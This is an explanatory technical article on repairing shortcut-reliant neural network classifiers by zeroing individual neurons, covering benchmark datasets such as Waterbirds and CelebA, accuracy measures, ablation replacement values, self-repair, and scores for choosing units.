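# Zeroing individual neurons after training to remove shortcut reliance: effects on robustness and average accuracy

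## Shortcuts, groups and the units of a network

Zeroing neurons after training is a way to repair a neural network that bases its decisions partly on the wrong evidence. A neural network classifier sorts inputs into classes (birds by type, skin lesions by whether they are cancerous) by passing them through layers of small computing elements called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the labels on a set of examples. To repair the network, an engineer sets the output of selected neurons to zero and leaves the weights unchanged. The engineer hopes that those neurons carried the wrong evidence and little else.

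A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. Many papers call it a "spurious feature". A *core feature* does define the class. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) mention networks that recognised pneumonia by the metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals. The tokens are the shortcut, and the signs of disease in the lung are the core feature.

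### How ordinary training comes to use a shortcut

The standard example is a data set called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The landscapes show either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95 per cent of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The classifier has to name the type of bird, so the bird's shape is a core feature and the background is a shortcut.

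Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss over the training examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. It is calculated without reference to the background, but a rule based only on the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly. The background is also easy to read because it fills much of the picture with a typical colour and texture. When two cues both predict the label, ERM tends to favour the one that is easier to learn, as Ye and colleagues explain.

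The usual loss function, cross-entropy, then makes the network's early reliance on the background hard to undo. The loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the score of the correct class has size 1 − *p*, so an image affects training less as *p* approaches 1. If the background has already brought *p* to 0.99 for a gull over the sea, the gradient has size 0.01, compared with 0.5 when *p* was 0.5, and the network learns almost nothing more from that image about what a gull looks like. The 240 images in which the background doesn't match the bird still produce large gradients, but a large network has enough weights to fit them more or less one at a time.

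The experiments of Sagawa and colleagues fit this account. They trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on Waterbirds. After one pass through the data, it classified 86.2 per cent of the training images correctly, but only 7.1 per cent in its worst combination of bird and background. Some of that failure may be unrelated to backgrounds, because 77 per cent of the training images show landbirds, and a network inclined to answer "landbird" will miss many waterbirds on any background. After 300 passes, the network classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on average and 60.0 per cent in its worst combination. It had fitted the training images with rare combinations of bird and background without learning a rule that worked reliably on new images like them. When the researchers heavily penalised large weights, which makes it harder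 to fit individual images, training accuracy was 97.6 per cent on average but only 35.7 per cent in the worst combination.

Networks can also learn shortcuts from data much simpler than photographs. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) trained a small network on points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. The horizontal coordinate alone separates most of the points. Ordinary training produced an almost straight vertical boundary, so the network's predictions barely depended on the vertical coordinate, although a curved boundary would have separated the classes by a wider margin.

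### Groups, and the data sets that have them

A *group* is the set of all examples that share a class and a value of the shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Two classes and two backgrounds give four groups. The shortcut agrees with the label in the majority groups but not in the minority groups. Each group's share of the test set matters as much for the reported numbers as its share of the training set, and the two shares can differ greatly. *Mind the GAP* (2024) reports the counts below, and the percentages are calculated from them.

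| Data set | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 (44.0%) | 9,767 (48.9%) |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 (41.1%) | 7,535 (37.7%) |
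| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,480 (12.4%) |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 (0.9%) | 180 (0.9%) |

In the Waterbirds test set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues chose this split because a test set with the training mix would have had too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. They split the validation set, the images held back for tuning, in the same way. This is convenient for researchers but somewhat unrealistic because, as Le and colleagues point out, any method tuned on that set uses data from which the shortcut has already been removed.

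CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from non-blond, and the shortcut is gender, since 94 per cent of the blond people in the training set are women. Gender predicts hair colour much better for men, only 2 per cent of whom are blond, than for women, a quarter of whom are. The training and test sets have nearly the same mix of groups. The test set contains just 180 blond men, so an accuracy near one half in that group has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, and small differences between methods there mean little. Researchers also alter the mix, and results from different versions are not comparable. *HSFM* (2026), for example, includes a harsher version with 5,000 training images each of blond women and non-blond men, but only 100 each of blond men and non-blond women.

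The ISIC (International Skin Imaging Collaboration) dataset consists of photographs of skin lesions that a classifier must sort into benign and malignant. Some of the benign images contain a brightly coloured patch beside the lesion. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le and colleagues used a training set with 5,526 benign images with a patch, 6,314 benign images without one, 1,571 malignant images without one, and no malignant images with one. A network trained on these images can therefore learn that a patch means "benign". To test for this, Le and colleagues added patches to 479 malignant test images. Rulers are another shortcut in the collection. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports a rough count that found a ruler or similar measure in 13 per cent of the cancerous images and 5 per cent of the benign ones, and the networks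 in that study had learned this association.

For the *Bias in Bios* data set, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and inferred each person's gender from the pronouns. The classifier has to predict the occupation from the biography without its first sentence, because that sentence states the occupation. Deleting first names and gendered pronouns narrowed the differences in accuracy between men and women but did not close them, so the shortcut cannot be removed by deleting a handful of words.

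Work on zeroing units uses a reduced dataset from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) that includes only professors and nurses. The ambiguous set, used for training, contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts the label perfectly and the labels cannot separate the shortcut from the task. The balanced set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. A classifier built on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and trained on the ambiguous set named the right profession for 61.9 per cent of the balanced set. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time, so it was in effect classifying gender.

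### Three ways to count correct answers

Write *a* for the accuracy within a group and *s* for that group's share of the test set. Three measures follow.

- *Worst-group accuracy* is the smallest *a*.
- *Average accuracy* is the share of all test examples that the network classifies correctly, which equals the sum of *s* × *a* over the groups.
- *Group-balanced accuracy* is the plain mean of the *a* values, with every group counting equally.

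Results from Le and colleagues for an ordinarily trained network on CelebA show how much the three can differ. Their training set, which does not follow the official split, had only 1,558 non-blond women, so being a woman is a much stronger cue for blond hair there than in the full dataset.

| Group | Test images | Share of test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond woman | 14,415 | 44.3% | 78.5% |
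| Non-blond man | 13,391 | 41.1% | 98.9% |
| Blond woman | 4,463 | 13.7% | 98.9% |
| Blond man | 285 | 0.9% | 50.2% |

Worst-group accuracy is 50.2 per cent, the accuracy on blond men. Average accuracy is 0.443 × 78.5 + 0.411 × 98.9 + 0.137 × 98.9 + 0.009 × 50.2, or 89.4 per cent. Group-balanced accuracy is (78.5 + 98.9 + 98.9 + 50.2) / 4, or 81.6 per cent. Classifying every blond man correctly would raise average accuracy by only 0.4 points, but group-balanced accuracy by more than twelve.

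On Waterbirds, by contrast, the share of waterbirds on land is more than nine times as large in the test set as in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues weight their Waterbirds average by each group's share of the training set, while *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) defines it as an average over groups. This is one reason papers report different averages for similar models.

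### What counts as a unit

A *unit* is one hidden element of a network that an engineer can switch off. What that means in practice depends on the architecture.

In a fully connected layer, a unit is a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function, usually one that replaces negative values with zero. The result, called the unit's activation, is a single number for each input image or text.

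In a convolutional network such as the ResNet-50, each unit is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the image. The filter outputs a map of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position, and zeroing the filter sets its whole map to zero. Just before its final layer, a ResNet-50 averages each of its last 2,048 maps down to one number. The final classifier receives only those 2,048 numbers, so they are a natural place to look for units that respond to water.

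Transformers, the design behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to the values in that list in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small fully connected network, the MLP, processes each token separately. In the narrow sense, a neuron is a hidden unit of the MLP. *Sparse Feature Circuits* uses the word more broadly, for a single coordinate of the MLP output, the attention output or the residual stream. Two studies that report zeroing "neurons" in a transformer may therefore have removed different things.

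A unit also differs from a weight, which is a single connection. The method in *Out of Spuriousity* removes individual weights, which is finer-grained than removing whole neurons because a neuron can lose some of its inputs and keep the rest.

### The argument for zeroing units

The case for the repair comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Certain units carry the shortcut, and an engineer can find them.
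2. Those units carry little core signal.
3. The network that remains still decides well.

Therefore, zeroing those units removes the network's reliance on the shortcut at small cost.

Premise 1 claims both that a shortcut sits in a few units and that the engineer has the data to identify them. The first claim could be true without the second. The engineer decides which units to zero using *selection data*, which consists of examples and any labels they carry. For Waterbirds, this might be a few hundred images labeled with both bird and background.

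Premise 2 rules out *entangled units*, whose output depends on both the shortcut and core features. If a unit responds to both water and webbed feet, zeroing it removes both signals. Premise 3 concerns everything the engineer leaves in place, including a final layer whose weights were trained while all the units were active. If the conclusion is right, worst-group accuracy will rise substantially and average accuracy will fall slightly or not at all.

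Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, defend a similar argument about the units of a sparse autoencoder rather than the network's own neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer, mostly inactive code, in the hope that each element will represent one property. They accept all three premises for that code but reject premise 2 for ordinary neurons, and they expect that muting such neurons directly "would decrease performance catastrophically".

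## What setting a unit to zero does to a decision

The effect of zeroing a unit in the last hidden layer can be calculated by hand, because each class score is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs. There is no such formula for earlier layers, where the change passes through other units, some of which can partly compensate for the missing one.

### The last hidden layer

The score of a class is a constant offset plus a term for each unit in the last hidden layer. Each term is the unit's activation multiplied by its weight for that class. If a unit has activation *a* and weight *w*, setting it to zero removes its term and changes the score by −*wa*.

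The network chooses the class with the highest score, so its decision depends on differences between scores. The *margin* is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and it is positive when the decision is right. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use this quantity to follow a prediction as they disable parts of a network. Suppose there are two classes, and a unit has weight *w* for the correct class and *v* for the wrong one. Then

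new margin = old margin − (*w* − *v*)*a*.

The term (*w* − *v*)*a* is the unit's contribution to the margin. Zeroing the unit makes a right decision wrong if the contribution is larger than the old margin, and makes a wrong decision right if the contribution is more negative than the old margin. Otherwise the decision doesn't change.

A waterbird photographed in a forest might score 1.2 for "waterbird" and 2.0 for "landbird", giving a margin (the correct class's score minus the other's) of −0.8. If a unit that responds to trees has an activation of 1.5 and weights of −0.3 for "waterbird" and 0.9 for "landbird", it contributes (−0.3 − 0.9) × 1.5 = −1.8 to the margin. Zeroing the unit raises the margin to 1.0 and corrects the decision. For a landbird in the same forest, the unit contributes +1.8, so zeroing it causes a new error if the original margin was between 0 and 1.8.

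With more than two classes, the correct class must score higher than every other class after zeroing, and the highest-scoring wrong class may have changed. Zeroing several units in this layer removes the sum of their contributions from the difference between any two class scores. Zeroing a unit doesn't affect the decision if the unit has the same weight for every class or if its activation on that input was already zero.

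Setting a single unit to zero can be enough to change a network's decision. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and replaced its final layer with one that uses only 20 to 30 units per class. For over 30 per cent of the images that the new network misclassified, setting one unit to zero produced the right answer. But they chose the unit separately for each image, knowing that the answer was wrong. Zeroing a unit permanently would also remove its contribution on images where it was useful.

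A sparse final layer also relies on fewer units for each decision than an ordinary one. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten units with the largest weights for each class, accuracy fell from 72.2 to 69.8 per cent with the sparse layer, but from 74.0 to 58.5 per cent with the ordinary layer. So zeroing a single unit probably changes fewer decisions in an ordinary network.

Since a unit has a different weight for each class, zeroing it harms some classes more than others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that most units in its image networks mattered to a subset of classes rather than equally to all. This unevenness is easy to miss in an overall accuracy figure.

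### A toy classifier

A classifier with two inputs is enough to see what this does to the groups. The label is +1 or −1, equally often. The core signal *c* is the label plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shortcut *s* is also +1 or −1, and it matches the label in 95 per cent of training cases. The classifier computes

score = *c* + 1.5*s*

and answers +1 if the score is positive.

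The weight of 1.5 is close to the best for such data. If the noise is independent of the shortcut, the core signal changes the log-odds of the label by 2*c*, and the shortcut changes them by ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 in the direction of its sign. Halving the total gives *c* + 1.47*s* and doesn't change any decision. A classifier must therefore rely on the shortcut about this much to maximise accuracy on the training mix.

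The margin here is the score multiplied by the label, so a prediction is correct when the margin is positive. In the majority groups, the margin is 2.5 plus noise and accuracy is 99.4 per cent. In the minority groups, the shortcut favours the wrong answer, so the margin is −0.5 plus noise and accuracy is 30.9 per cent. Setting *s* to zero makes the margin 1 plus noise and accuracy 84.1 per cent in every group. This corrects 53.3 per cent of all minority examples and introduces errors on 15.2 per cent of all majority examples. It corrects no majority examples, because the shortcut always increased their margin.

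This toy example is built to satisfy all three premises of the argument for zeroing. The shortcut has its own unit, that unit carries no core signal, and the rest of the network decides as well as is possible from *c* alone.

### When zero is not neutral

Suppose the shortcut unit outputs 0 or 2 instead of −1 or +1. Call its output *u*, and let the classifier compute *c* + 1.5*u* − 1.5. The offset of −1.5 compensates for the change in the unit's output, so the classifier makes the same decisions as before. Zeroing the unit leaves the offset in place, so the score becomes *c* − 1.5, which biases every decision towards −1.

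| Label | Shortcut | Before | −1/+1 unit at zero | 0/2 unit at zero | 0/2 unit at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 99.4% | 84.1% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| +1 | −1 | 30.9% | 84.1% | 30.9% | 84.1% |
| −1 | +1 | 30.9% | 84.1% | 99.4% | 84.1% |
| −1 | −1 | 99.4% | 84.1% | 99.4% | 84.1% |

Zeroing the 0/2 unit removes the reliance on the shortcut, so accuracy within each class no longer depends on *s*. But it only moves the errors from one pair of groups to another. Worst-group accuracy is still 30.9 per cent, and group-balanced accuracy is still 65.1 per cent.

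For example, suppose the unit responds to water and +1 means "waterbird". Zeroing the unit cannot correct a misclassified waterbird on land, because the unit is already at zero for that image. It does help classify landbirds on water, because the unit was pushing them towards the wrong class. For waterbirds on water, it removes support for the correct class that the offset was there to balance.

Real image classifiers are more like this second toy example than the first. The final layer of a ResNet-50 receives 2,048 numbers, each the average of a map in which the network has set all negative values to zero. Any unit that ever responds therefore has a mean above zero, and training has fitted the offsets with those means in place. Zeroing one weak unit may shift the balance between classes too little to matter, but the shifts add up if an engineer zeroes dozens of units that mostly favour the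 same class.

*Mean ablation* avoids the tilt here by fixing the unit at its average output over a reference set. When both shortcut values are equally common, the mean of *u* is 1, the score becomes *c* again, and accuracy is 84.1 per cent in all four groups. In the last layer, this is the same as zeroing the unit and adding its weight times its mean to the offset. Refitting the offset on labelled examples is another way to correct it.

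However, the reference set for mean ablation has to suit the purpose. Only about a quarter of the Waterbirds training images show water. If a quarter of the toy's reference examples likewise had *s* = +1, the mean of *u* would be 0.5 and the score would become *c* − 0.75. Mean ablation would then remove only half of the tilt, leaving accuracy at 59.9 per cent for label +1 and 96.0 per cent for label −1.

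### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers use four main replacements for a unit's output, but only three of them (zero, the mean and a learned value) are constants that an engineer could build into a repaired network.

| Replacement | Value used | Accuracy in the 0/2 toy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 on every input | 30.9% for label +1, 99.4% for label −1 |
| Mean | the unit's average over a reference set | 84.1% in every group, if the set is balanced |
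| Resampled | the unit's output on another input drawn at random | 65.1% in every group |
| Learned | the constant that minimises a chosen loss | 84.1% in every group, if the data are balanced |

Resampling treats the groups equally in the toy example, but it adds or subtracts 1.5 at random, so accuracy in every group is the average of 99.4 and 30.9 per cent, or about 65 per cent. Resampling is therefore useful for experiments on networks but a poor way to repair them.

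*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into two parts. *Deletion* is the loss of the information that the component's output carried about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm from false information introduced by the replacement value. Later layers may then produce the output that suits a different input, or they may receive a combination of activations that never occurred in training. In the toy example where the unit outputs 0 or 2, zero is the normal output when *s* = −1, so zeroing the unit causes spoofing by giving every example the activation of one with *s* = −1. For the unit that outputs −1 or +1, zero is midway between the two normal values and favours neither class.

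Their method, *optimal ablation*, sets a component to the constant that does the least damage on average, which they find by gradient descent starting from the mean. Any replacement independent of the input deletes the same information, so if zeroing does more damage than the best constant, they attribute the excess to spoofing.

Li and Janson measured this excess in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and 12 MLPs. The task was to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. They removed one head or MLP at a time and recorded how far the model's output moved from the original. This loss averaged 0.0584 with zeroing, 0.0559 with resampling, 0.0405 with the mean and 0.0035 with the learned constant. For the median component, the loss with the learned constant was 11 per cent of the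 loss with zeroing. By their reasoning, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing came from the choice of zero. A whole head is much larger than one neuron, so the proportion may be different for single units.

A learned constant is suitable for repairing a biased classifier only if the engineer changes the target it is fitted to. Li and Janson minimise the distance from the original model's output, which in a biased classifier already depends on the shortcut. Correct labels on a group-balanced set would be a better target. There is also less to gain from learning the constant in the last hidden layer, because all later computation is linear, and Li and Janson show that in this case the unit's mean activation already minimises the squared change in the output.

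Experiments have given conflicting results on whether zero or the mean is the better default. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found that zeroing gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They point out that zero is arbitrary and that later parts of the network may rely on a unit's average output as if it were a constant offset. This happens in the 0/2 toy.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on units that language models use for grammar. In five models whose mean activations were close to zero, the drops in performance under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where many means were well away from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

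Contrary to the toy example, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, zeroing filters did significantly less damage than fixing them at their means. A possible explanation is that many filters output zero on most images and rarely output anything close to their small, nonzero mean. An engineer repairing an image classifier would do well to try both methods.

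Shah and colleagues warn that with all these methods, "ablation is not removal." The ablated unit stays in the network with an unusual output, which shifts later activations away from their usual distribution. Li and Janson add that almost any change to an internal unit has this effect, because the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. They therefore consider unusual activations harmful only when later computation is sensitive to the difference.

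Spoofing is a measurement error when someone is studying a network, but in a repaired network it harms performance, because the replacement value stays in place for all future decisions.

Training can reduce the damage from zeroing a unit. *Dropout* sets random units to zero during training, so later layers learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson note that dropout also encourages networks to spread the same computation over many components. A classifier trained with dropout may therefore tolerate zeroing better but be harder to repair if copies of the shortcut remain in other units.

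### Zeroing weights and zeroing activations

Papers use "zeroing" for operations that can leave a unit at different values. Setting all of a unit's outgoing weights to zero is equivalent to setting its activation to zero, since either way the unit contributes nothing to the next layer. Setting its incoming weights to zero leaves its bias term in place, so a unit with a bias term of 0.7 outputs 0.7 on every input.

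In a convolutional network, setting a filter's weights to zero can leave the unit permanently on. In a ResNet-50, batch normalisation follows each filter. It subtracts an average stored during training, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Suppose the stored average is −4, the standard deviation is 2, the scale is 1 and the shift is 0.5. A filter with all its weights at zero produces 0, which batch normalisation turns into (0 + 4)/2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for every input.

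ResNets also have connections that skip layers, so each of the last 2,048 maps is the sum of a filter's normalised output and a map carried forward from an earlier block. Zeroing the filter's weights leaves the carried-forward map in place. To remove a map's whole contribution to the class scores, the engineer has to zero its final averaged activation or the weights that lead out of it.

Readers need a method's description to tell which operation it uses. Shah and colleagues set filter weights to zero in their method, COAR. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) write "zero out" in *Neuron Shapley*, but they fix each filter at its mean output.

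### Units in earlier layers

Before the last hidden layer, weight times activation gives only the change in the input to the next layer. The effect on that layer's output also depends on the other inputs. For example, a later neuron might receive 2 from one unit and 3 from another, add a constant of −4, and replace negative totals with zero. Its output is 1. Removing the 2 lowers the output by only 1, to 0. Removing the 3, or both, has the same effect. The separate effects add up to 2 but the joint effect is 1, so effects can't simply be added here as they can in the last layer.

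Normalisation can link units that have no direct connection. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure *S* of the stream's overall size. Taking out a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive the resulting change in a score when nothing else responds:

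change in score = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × old score + (*S*/*S′*) × change in the component's own contribution,

where *S′* is the size after the ablation. Take a score of 10 and a component that contributes 0.5. If *S*/*S′* is 1.02, removing the component changes the score by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, not by −0.5. For one attention head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, *S*/*S′* was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases with resampling, 99 per cent with the mean and every case with zeroing. Rushing and Nanda therefore advise against zeroing in studies of this kind.

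The terms of their formula combine to (*S*/*S′*) × (old score + change in contribution), so the final rescaling multiplies every class's score by the same factor. Apart from the effect of any constants added afterwards, this rescaling can enlarge the margin between two classes but cannot change which one scores higher. Normalisation earlier in a transformer may still alter decisions, because nonlinear layers follow it. This does not happen in a ResNet-50 at inference, because its batch normalisation uses stored values that ablation does not change.

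Other components can also offset a loss, and this can change decisions. Researchers call this offsetting *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues found an early case in GPT-2 small. When they disabled the attention heads that copy the right name into the answer, other heads, which they called backup heads, began to copy it. They suspected dropout was the cause, but McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a language model trained without dropout (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

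McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They measured how much this changed the score of the model's preferred answer, both with every other layer's output held at its original value (the *direct effect*) and with later layers responding as usual (the *total effect*). In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Part of this recovery came from attention layers that contributed more than before, and the rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading answer and now lowered it less.

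Compensation is much less regular for single heads. Rushing and Nanda tested individual heads on about a million tokens of ordinary text and found that self-repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair more than made up for the loss, so the correct word scored higher after the ablation than before. A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair, but they were not the same ones each time. In the example they examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

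Self-repair may be less purposeful than its name suggests. Suppose one unit adds 1 to a score, and a later neuron that reads this unit subtracts 0.7. Removing the unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair generally works like this. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied those neurons' activations in steps and measured the contributions of 81 later elements, such as single neurons. The contributions of 68 elements changed roughly linearly with the size of the intervention, and 52 of those moved in the opposite direction to the signal. This opposition existed before any ablation, and removing the signal also removed the opposition. The experiment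 covered one task with a one-word answer, so it doesn't rule out other mechanisms elsewhere.

Ahmad and colleagues also place every replacement value on a single scale. A dose of +1 leaves the unit's signal as it was, 0 removes the difference between two contrasting inputs, and −1 reverses it. If each example in the toy is paired with a copy that has the opposite shortcut, zeroing the −1/+1 unit is a dose of 0 for every example. Zeroing the 0/2 unit fully reverses the signal for the half of the examples with *s* = +1 (a dose of −1) and changes nothing for the half with *s* = −1 (a dose of +1).

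Other studies support the idea of a standing opposition, but only as a partial explanation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, even without ablation. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers but still has backup heads, so the pattern cannot explain every case.

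Estimates of normalisation's role also differ. Rushing and Nanda loosely put its contribution at roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, whereas Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in their experiment to it. The figures are not directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues reversed signals instead of removing them, and reversing a signal need not shrink the residual stream. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested normalisation's role in GPT-2 small by holding the normalisation values fixed during ablation. The known backup heads stood out slightly more clearly than when the values could change, so rescaling does not create them.

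Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined networks that make predictions from tables of data. When the researchers skipped a middle or late layer, performance dropped and then recovered over the following layers, but it mostly did not recover when they skipped an early one. McGrath and colleagues cite earlier work in which residual networks, the family that includes the ResNet-50, behaved like collections of shallower networks. That gives some reason to expect compensation in an image classifier, but it doesn't show how strong the compensation would be.

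These experiments mostly removed signals that supported a right answer, and none removed a shortcut. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two, so later layers could plausibly restore a shortcut in the same way. If they restored 70 per cent of the shortcut's contribution in the toy model, the remaining weight on *s* would be 1.05 and minority accuracy would be 48.0 per cent instead of 84.1.

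Zeroing a unit can also overcorrect. Suppose the toy's weight of 1.5 is the sum of one unit that adds 2*s* and another that subtracts 0.5*s*. If the second unit responds to the background independently of the first, zeroing only the first leaves a score of *c* − 0.5*s*. The shortcut now has a negative weight, so minority accuracy rises to 93.3 per cent but majority accuracy falls to 69.1 per cent.

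## Units that respond to a shortcut and units that cause the error

Zeroing a unit that responds to the shortcut can make a classifier rely on the shortcut more. Suppose again that the toy classifier's weight of 1.5 on *s* comes from two units, one with a weight of +2.0 and the other with a weight of −0.5. Both units output *s*, so their activations are identical on every input, but zeroing the first lowers the classifier's weight on *s* to −0.5, while zeroing the second raises it to 2.0.

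| Units zeroed | Score that remains | Minority accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | *c* + 1.5*s* | 30.9% | 99.4% |
| The −0.5 unit | *c* + 2.0*s* | 15.9% | 99.9% |
| The +2.0 unit | *c* − 0.5*s* | 93.3% | 69.1% |
| Both | *c* | 84.1% | 84.1% |

The −0.5 unit partly cancelled the shortcut, so zeroing it cuts minority accuracy by about half. Zeroing only the +2.0 unit overcorrects. An engineer who looked only at minority accuracy would stop after zeroing that unit, although zeroing both units gives higher worst-group accuracy.

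### Encoding, use and direction

A unit *encodes* the shortcut if its activation varies with it. The classifier *uses* the unit if changing the activation changes the class scores. The unit *pushes towards the wrong answer* on a minority example if it contributes negatively to the margin there. Both toy units encode *s*, and the classifier uses both, but only the +2.0 unit pushes minority examples towards the wrong answer. A unit that output *s* with a weight of zero would encode the shortcut without affecting any decision.

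In the last hidden layer, the product *wd* measures how much a unit's response to the shortcut affects the score, where *w* is the unit's weight in the score and *d* is the average change in its activation when the shortcut goes from −1 to +1 within one class. The product is zero if the unit doesn't respond to the shortcut on average or if the classifier ignores the unit. It is positive if the unit favours the class that the shortcut predicts. The sum of *wd* over all units equals the gap between the average margins of the majority and minority groups. In the toy example, this is 2.0 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 3, the distance from −0.5 to 2.5. A repair has to bring the sum close to zero, which depends as much on the units left in place as on the ones zeroed.

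Researchers often test whether a network encodes a property by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the property can be extracted, but it is no evidence for or against the network using it. Elazar and colleagues made this argument in 2021, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). They removed the property from the activations and measured how the network's behaviour changed. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen directions.

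Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch for single neurons. They ranked the 768 neurons in each of several layers of a multilingual language model by how much they revealed about grammatical properties such as gender and tense. One probe-based ranking was the best at selecting small sets of neurons that predict a property. But altering its highest-ranked neurons usually affected the model's grammar less than altering those ranked highest by a simple difference in means.

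Zeroing neurons was a poor test of whether the model used them in these experiments. When Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 50 top-ranked neurons for grammatical gender in Spanish, the model made errors on only 1 per cent of words. When they shifted 50 such neurons towards their values for the other gender, it made errors on 49 per cent of words, and on 37 per cent it produced the right word in the wrong gender. They shifted each neuron by up to eight times the difference between its average values for the two genders, so the result doesn't show how much the model depends on these neurons at ordinary values. The low error rate after zeroing is also ambiguous, because other neurons in the layer may carry the same information.

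Observing activations can still narrow the search. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) found that, in small networks, measuring where information about a variable flowed suggested useful places to intervene. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested written explanations of what individual neurons respond to, and found little or no evidence that the neurons had the corresponding effects on the model's output.

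### Scores computed from activations and gradients

The simplest score for choosing units is the correlation between a unit's activation *a* and the shortcut:

correlation = cov(*a*, *s*) / (sd(*a*) × sd(*s*)).

For a shortcut with two values, Antverg and Belinkov's difference in means is

|mean of *a* when *s* = +1 − mean of *a* when *s* = −1|.

This difference favours units with large activations, because it doesn't divide by the spread.

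On ordinary training data, both scores can also be high for a unit that responds only to core features. In the toy example, the shortcut matches the label in 95 per cent of cases, so the core signal *c* has a correlation of 0.64 with *s*. Its difference in means is 1.8, almost as large as the 2.0 of a unit that outputs *s* itself. Zeroing every unit with a high score would therefore remove units that detect core features as well as those that detect the shortcut. Comparing examples within a class, or using group-balanced data, avoids this.

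Paired inputs that differ only in the shortcut avoid it too. For *n* pairs, the contrast score is

(1/*n*) × the sum over pairs of |*a* on one input − *a* on the other|.

Taking the absolute value before averaging discards the direction of each change. A unit whose activation rises in half the pairs and falls by the same amount in the other half therefore scores as high as one whose activation rises by that amount in every pair.

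| Score on the toy's training data | +2.0 unit | −0.5 unit | Unit that outputs *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with *s* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Difference in means | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Contrast between pairs | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
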